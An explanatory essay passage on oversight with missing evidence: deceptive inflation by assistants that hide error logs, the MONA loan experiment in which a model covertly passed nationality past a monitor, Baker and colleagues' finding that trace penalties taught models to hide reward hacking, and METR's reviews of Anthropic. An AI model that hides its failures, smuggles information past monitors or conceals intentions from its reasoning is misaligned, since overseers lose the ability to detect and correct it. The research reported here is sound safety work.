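Deceptive inflation can occur without proxy substitution. Even if the grader gives a silent log the same weight throughout training, the assistant will still learn to produce silent logs. Proxy substitution makes the problem worse by giving the proxy more weight, and so more reward, from the start. This is why a modest preference that barely affects an AI judge's accuracy on ordinary answers could do much more damage in training.

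The installation examples are tiny and the graders are simulated, but there is some evidence that human graders can be misled too. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which people had limited time or expertise to check language models' answers and programs. The models misled them into overestimating how well the models had performed.

### Correcting for what the grader missed

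A developer who knows what the grader could see, and what the grader would infer from it, can account for both in training. Lang and colleagues tested this in four cases with simulated graders. Ordinary training selected the wrong behaviour in all four, while the corrected version selected the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those three results to luck.

The remaining failure involved an assistant that could suppress error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so we cannot infer from the grader's choices how it would value each case. A reward model could give an absurdly high score to success with errors suppressed and still match every choice the grader made, and collecting more of the same feedback would not fix this.

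Lang and Forré propose modelling the grader's beliefs about a few features that matter, since nobody can imagine every possible course of events. If the robot's grader approves, and we know it thought the hand was holding the ball, the approval should count in favour of holding the ball. This lets a developer learn the right values from mistaken verdicts. It works only if the grader's beliefs vary enough across records. In particular, the grader can sometimes miss any harmful feature that can occur, but must believe it is present often enough for the verdicts to reveal how bad it is.

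Describing a person's beliefs by hand would be impractical, so they suggest having a language model imitate the person. A developer might instruct the model to think like a typical human grader, or use an earlier version of the model that has similar blind spots. They describe this part of the proposal as speculative.

The paper's simplest suggestion is to train the reward model only on what the grader saw, if the grader lacked information that no amount of skill could recover. Suppose a grader approves an installation because the log shows no errors, but the full record contains a hidden one. A reward model trained on the full record learns from this approval that such errors are acceptable. If it is trained on the log alone, it learns that visible errors are bad, and might recognise the hidden error when it later scores full records. Withholding information from the reward model could therefore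 make it more accurate, because the verdicts it learns from would be based on the same evidence it sees. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well reward models would generalise from logs to full records.

### Annotators who lack context

The people who label training data may also lack information about who wrote it. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied labels used to train software that detects offensive posts on Twitter. They found that posts with features of African American English tended to be rated more toxic. Models trained on the labels learned this association and were up to twice as likely to label posts in that dialect offensive as they were to label other posts offensive.

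The researchers then told some annotators that a post was probably in African American English, and these annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A phrase that sounds hostile in one dialect can be friendly in another, so knowing the dialect may have helped the annotators interpret the words. The French recruiters who could see a minority applicant's name may have made a similar allowance for a gap in the résumé.

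Annotators judged the same words less harshly when they had the extra information, so a model trained on labels from annotators without it would learn the harsher reading. The experiment doesn't prove that the information made the labels more accurate, because annotators may have become reluctant to flag anything by a writer they assumed was black, even posts that deserved it.

Reward models have a similar bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested them on paired texts in what they call African American Language and White Mainstream English. The pairs included machine translations and human-written texts. The models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on average when the texts were in African American Language, and frequently gave those texts lower scores.

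Mire and colleagues point out that preference judgements are subjective and that annotators are often unrepresentative. Either problem could produce this bias, and so could annotators misreading an unfamiliar dialect. The study didn't vary what the annotators knew, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, a chatbot trained with such a reward model would tend to learn that the dialect itself lowers its score.

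### When a helpful assistant would hide something

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants would ever hide information. They count an action as hiding information only if another action would have had the same effects and given the user more information, in Blackwell's sense.

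Such an assistant often prefers to reveal its failures. In one example, it installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, gaining 1 point if the installation worked and losing 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the user would lose half a point on average by running the experiment, and so doesn't run it. When logging is on, the user runs it only after a successful installation and gains half a point on average. The assistant therefore turns logging on, whereas one trained for the grader's approval may learn to hide errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to hide anything if it has no private information and the user responds in the best possible way.

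An assistant with private information may need to hide things if it can't communicate in any other way. Suppose a user sees a list of ten versions of a program and doesn't know which will work with the other software on the computer. The assistant knows but can't send messages, so it removes the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides the fact that a version is available, but if the user knows the assistant's rule, the shorter list is more informative than the full one.

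The assistant may also hide things to learn what the user wants. For example, it may disguise the available options so that the user's choice reveals a more important preference. The assistant doesn't need to do this either if the user can just say what they prefer.

The last reason is that the user makes mistakes. Suppose a command has two settings, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 points. A manual shows which setting is better and by how much, whereas a short summary shows only which is better. The user chooses by the same formula as the grader in RLHF, with *β* equal to 1, so the user makes more mistakes when the settings are closer in value.

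With the manual, the user picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86 points. With the summary, the user treats the better setting as worth 4, picks it 98% of the time, and averages 3.93 points. The manual leads to many more mistakes, but almost all of them happen when the better setting is worth only 1, so the summary's advantage is small. If the better setting were worth 1 or 3 instead, the manual would do slightly better, averaging 1.79 points to the summary's 1.76.

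Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but length plays no part in their calculation. The summary helps only because it keeps the user from learning that the choice is sometimes unimportant. The example shows that less information can help a fallible overseer, but it is not evidence that graders do better with shorter documents.

They also simulated a user choosing among five products. Each product's value depended partly on a quality that only the user could see and partly on one that the assistant might know about. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, effectively making the choice itself, even though it had private information about only two products. As the user became more discerning, hiding products lost more value because it wasted what the user knew.

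All of these results assume that the assistant shares the user's goals. A developer might reasonably give a grader a summary instead of a long log, but should not let the system under training decide what the summary includes, because a system rewarded for the grader's approval could learn to leave out its failures.

### The loan-review experiment

Training can also teach a model to defeat a redaction. In the loan-review experiment in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to assess invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote the full application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. A second copy of Flash, kept fixed during training, monitored the rewrite and penalised any reference to nationality.

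The researchers designed the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while having money left over after expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The model would therefore get more reward if nationality somehow reached the second step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step partly for what it makes possible later. Under this training, the model's decisions became more accurate than they could have been without nationality. Yet the monitor found almost nothing wrong, with an average penalty below 0.002 on a scale that goes up to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The model did much worse, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. In the first step, the model had learned to pass nationality on in a form the monitor did not catch. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the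 experiment, Farquhar says even a human reviewer would have trouble noticing this without comparing two versions side by side.

The redacted police reports in California leaked clues to race that were already in the text. In the loan experiment, training created the leak, because the model received more reward when the information reached the grader. A developer could therefore test a redaction before training, find no leak, and still have one afterward.

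A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the model to conceal nationality. The researchers reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out of the text and passed it on covertly. Farquhar and colleagues think that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, and that the reward for correct decisions then taught it to transmit the information without mentioning it openly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding results can defeat a redaction, but weaker evidence that penalising a model's text teaches it to conceal things.

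### Rewarding each step separately

The paper's remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Training rewards each step only for its own score, so the model gets no extra reward for writing an application in a way that helps its later decision. To keep the model from becoming short-sighted, an overseer can add a reward for steps that look useful for the rest of the task. In the loan experiment, the monitor's penalty on the rewrite served this purpose.

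With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected the decisions. The model was less accurate than with ordinary training, but about as accurate as it could be without using nationality. This loss of accuracy was intended. In other tasks, MONA could prevent a model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee.

The overseer's approval must not depend on the outcome. The researchers tried scoring each rewrite by passing it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the resulting loan decision was correct. Nationality began to influence the decisions again, because rewrites scored higher if they helped the later step.

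In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. The grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its programs did well on those tests but badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. This is close to deceptive inflation in a real language model, although the researchers had instructed the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

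MONA does not prevent a model from misleading a grader within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring. They intended it for more capable systems whose strategies people might not be able to follow.

### Keeping the reasoning trace from the grader

Developers sometimes deliberately withhold the reasoning trace from the grader, even though Baker and colleagues found that a monitor could be far more effective with it. If the grader also reads the trace and lowers the reward when it finds misconduct there, the model can recover the reward either by behaving better or by leaving the misconduct out of the trace.

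Baker and colleagues also tested this on coding tasks, by lowering a model's reward when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its trace. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With too much, the model learned to keep its intentions out of the trace while still exploiting flaws in the scoring at a significant rate. A trace without signs of reward hacking had become a worse proxy for good behaviour, because the model could avoid the penalty by leaving them out. Anyone who judged the model by its traces would have overestimated its improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on the trace, even if that means giving up some improvement in behaviour.

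Compared with the loan experiment, this is more direct evidence that penalising reasoning can make it less informative. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

Grading outputs alone also has a drawback, since the grader misses shortcuts that only the traces reveal. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts, of which 90 appear in its traces and 30 are obvious from its outputs. A grader that sees only outputs will miss at least 70, and may reward the model for each one. A grader that also reads the traces would catch at least 90 at first, but fewer as the model learned to stop mentioning them. If the developer keeps the traces out of grading, a separate monitor can keep finding those 90. The developer can then see which tasks invite shortcuts and correct the scoring before training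 again.

That works when the fault is in the scoring. But in the loan experiment, nationality predicted the correct decision, so a grader that looked only at decisions would always have rewarded the model for using it. An accurate trace would have revealed the problem but left the incentive in place. Farquhar doubts that companies could comfortably release a system whose monitor kept reporting misconduct, and expects political and perhaps regulatory pressure against releasing it. A developer in that position will be tempted to train the model until the reports stop. Farquhar instead proposes separating the rewards, so that a step trained against the monitor gets no reward from the final result.

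Hiding the trace from the grader also doesn't guarantee that the trace will be informative. The loan model left out nationality even when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it, and GPT-6 Astra's traces are often nearly empty. A developer needs to check separately how much misconduct the traces still reveal, for example by planting opportunities for shortcuts that a program can detect.

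Hiding the trace from the grader probably makes it only slightly less accurate on tasks where a program can check the result thoroughly, but much less accurate where only the reasoning would reveal a shortcut. Withholding the trace is easiest to justify if someone else reads it and acts on what they find, because otherwise the developer has made the grader less accurate to preserve evidence that nobody uses.

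## Redacted evidence in working oversight

Researchers can show an AI judge the same answer with and without its source. Organisations that oversee real systems rarely review the same case both ways, so their experience can show what an overseer missed or had to take on trust, but not whether hiding the evidence caused a worse verdict or more reliance on a proxy.

### An outside review of Anthropic's monitoring

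The AI developer Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It removes some material from the public versions but has let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read fuller ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August 2026 report for METR, using only the internal version. That part covered the risk that models with unintended goals would cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic rated this risk as low.

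Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI, including its tests of automated monitors and their limitations. Readers of the public version had to judge the monitoring from Anthropic's own account. The report also discloses failures. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted, and another in which training exposed models' reasoning traces to grading.

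Admitting embarrassing failures can serve as a proxy for completeness, because a company that does so seems less likely to be hiding worse ones. Mowshowitz found the report reassuring only on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. The examples METR saw are a reason to be careful with that assumption. But no second team judged the monitoring from the public version alone, so we don't know how much difference the examples made. The examples also affected one supporting argument more than the overall verdict, which rested mostly on the models' limited abilities.

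### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The same report shows how a public version can be accurate and still leave the wrong impression. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From that wording alone, a reader could reasonably have guessed 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

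In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what was left. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were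 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

The published numbers are therefore consistent with a wide range of answers, and the public has to trust METR's judgement about where in that range the answer lies, with METR's reputation as a proxy for the evidence. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

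### Who may redact what

Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and details of method after the company's comments. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced different terms for future work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing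 power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI set out its own terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

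| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data, staff interviews and the private risk report | Redact non-public information (Anthropic removed most of the key evidence) |
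| METR's team inside Anthropic, terms of October 2026 | Roughly what an employee can see | Require some redactions, but not veto it |
| Assessors inside OpenAI, terms of November 2026 | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Comparing the October review with the November assessment shows that a developer's right to redact is a poor guide to how much it will remove. The October evaluator had the weakest formal protection but published its review uncut, while the November evaluator had much more access and lost most of its best evidence to redaction. The comparison doesn't show that stronger rights or greater access cause more redaction, because the October review was light and based on a single document, whereas the November assessment drew on internal figures that competitors would like to have.

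### A document service whose engineers can't read the documents

Privacy creates a similar problem inside companies. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) describes a service at the software company Box in which a language model reads a contract and fills in fields such as the parties, the start date and the governing law. The engineers can't log customers' prompts or documents, so they can't check the answers themselves. An AI grader that sees the document scores each answer, and the engineers monitor the combined scores.

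At the time of the paper, the overall success rate was 82.1%. Scores were perfect for events, languages and products, but only 49.5% for ordinals (words such as "first" and "third"). Another display tracks which types of field customers ask for, so the engineers can tell whether the overall score fell because the model got worse or because customers began requesting harder fields. They can't see which clause the model misread, or why.

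How much the engineers can learn from these scores depends on the grader, which Han and Jalagam tested on public contracts that legal experts had labelled.

| Share of answers that matched | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model and experts | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Grader and experts | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Grader and model | 86.3% | 78.4% |

The grader was right more often than the model it was checking, but it agreed with the model more often than it should have. If the engineers had counted every answer the grader agreed with as a success, they would have measured a success rate of 86.3% when the true rate was 73.3%. The grader must therefore have accepted at least 13 wrong answers in every 100, about half of the model's errors. On hard cases, the measured success rate would have been 17 percentage points too high.

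The live grader gives each field a score between 0 and 1, so the size of the error in the real display may differ. The display is probably more useful for noticing a sudden drop than for judging how good the service is. Han and Jalagam don't compare their engineers with others who could read the documents, so we can't tell whether the privacy rule led to worse decisions.

### A résumé sorter that removes names

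*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits a tool that a Dutch national platform for academic jobs offers to hiring committees. The tool compares CVs with the job advertisement and suggests an order in which to read them, but the committee makes all the decisions. Before scoring a CV, the tool removes the applicant's name, contact details, address, date of birth and national identity number. It keeps the names of institutions because they are relevant to the job.

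The November 2026 audit used 300 CVs written by a language model, so the researchers knew exactly what the tool should have removed. The tool deleted every email address, 87.9% of phone numbers and 96.6% of surnames. The surname figure was 92.3% until the researchers discovered that a middle initial made the tool miss the whole name.

Mohammadi and colleagues also changed one detail at a time and scored all the CVs again.

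| Change to each CV | Average movement in score (out of 100) | CVs that entered or left the top 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Different phone number | 0.49 | 0 |
| Name replaced with a placeholder | 0.62 | 1 |
| Name swapped for one suggesting a particular gender and ethnicity (four sets) | 0.57 to 0.66 | 0 or 1 |
| Affiliations masked | 0.96 | 2 |

A phone number has nothing to do with merit, so its 0.49-point effect indicates how far almost any small edit moves a score. Names had barely more effect. Masking affiliations had about twice the effect of a phone number, but a committee would still have to read just as much of the pile to find nearly all the suitable candidates. However, the institutions were invented, and the tool might react more strongly to famous ones. The averages also ignore direction, so they don't show whether the small changes consistently favoured one group.

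The researchers did not measure the effect of affiliations both with and without names, so they could not detect proxy substitution. They did see one proxy become more informative when they weakened another. In their first batch of CVs, the language model had written longer ones for stronger candidates, so sorting by length alone put the best 75 at the top. When they produced a second batch with the same word limit for everyone, the correlation between length and quality fell from 0.86 to 0.40, but the correlation between quality and mentions of the publication venues named in the advertisement rose from 0.77 to 0.93. These figures show how closely features of the CVs tracked quality, not which features the tool relied on, and a different language model wrote the second batch. Even so, anyone who removes a proxy should check which remaining feature has become the best guide.

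Because the tool never receives applicants' gender or ethnicity, it also can't check whether its rankings disadvantage a group. Mohammadi and colleagues leave that check to the hiring committees.

### Full access in a secure setting

An organisation can let the overseer see all the evidence under conditions that prevent leaks, instead of redacting it. METR's November assessment came closest to this, and it took a lot of work. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

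METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Restricting access makes leaks less likely, but it also means that fewer colleagues can check a conclusion and outsiders can't repeat the work. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The benefit of access is harder to measure. METR could calculate the figure of 1.97 and criticise the public wording only because it had access to the private report. But no comparable team estimated Anthropic's progress without the report, so nobody knows how much worse such an estimate would have been.

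### A trusted intermediary

An intermediary can examine withheld evidence and report only a conclusion. METR does this for the public, and has sometimes reviewed the redactions too. In a 2025 pilot, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR asked for more evidence, and Anthropic revised the report several times during the review. METR assessed both the argument and the redactions, so the public could get an outsider's opinion of cuts it could not see.

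The intermediary may not have seen everything either. METR said after the pilot that it had assumed Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to see anything still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

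Box's AI grader is a much cheaper intermediary. It can check every document without a person reading any of them, but on the public contracts it accepted about half the errors. An organisation could regularly test such a grader on documents its staff are allowed to read, though these may differ from its customers' documents.

### Saying what is missing

Telling the overseer what was redacted takes little effort and reveals little. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and said that none had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text says otherwise. The November assessment instead has a table of the important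 evidence that METR could and could not discuss. A reader can tell from these statements that the public evidence is a much poorer guide in the November assessment than in the other two.

Even an honest list of redactions has limits. METR found some of the redactions difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, and a reader who learns that important evidence is missing may still not know which conclusion it supports.

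People may treat missing information as an answer if they aren't told it is missing. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one.

Nobody seems to have tested whether METR's notices improve readers' judgements. The best evidence that a notice can help comes from Shah and colleagues' experiment with warnings about gaps in a record, though the warning also made one AI judge raise false alarms again.

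### Letting the overseer ask or abstain

An overseer that can ask questions needs to see only the information that turns out to matter. For its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had to wait for the answers, but it could still change its verdict when they came, unlike an employer who has already rejected an applicant. We don't know what METR would have concluded without the answers.

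The résumé sorter provides a rare measurement of how much extra reading a tool's questions can cause, although it was not requesting redacted material. An early version selected the CV with the least certain prediction for the committee to label. In simulations with 120 labelled CVs, a committee using this version had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the suitable candidates, compared with 69% when the CVs to label were chosen at random and 65% with no labelling. Most of the CVs the tool selected came from unsuitable candidates whom the committee would otherwise have skipped. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced this feature with one that picks CVs from across the range of scores.

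Abstaining takes the overseer less work but leaves someone else to decide. METR did something in between when it reviewed the February report, which argued that a model automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The lack of public reports is a weak proxy, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it. But METR stated separately that it believed the conclusion and that the report had not established it. A reader who trusts the tests less than METR does can therefore reject the conclusion without guessing what METR relied on.

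An AI judge could give the same two verdicts, one on the answer and one on whether it had enough evidence to judge it, but it might still not recognise when evidence was missing. When Shah and colleagues let four AI judges report a conflict between a record and the texts, three rarely did.
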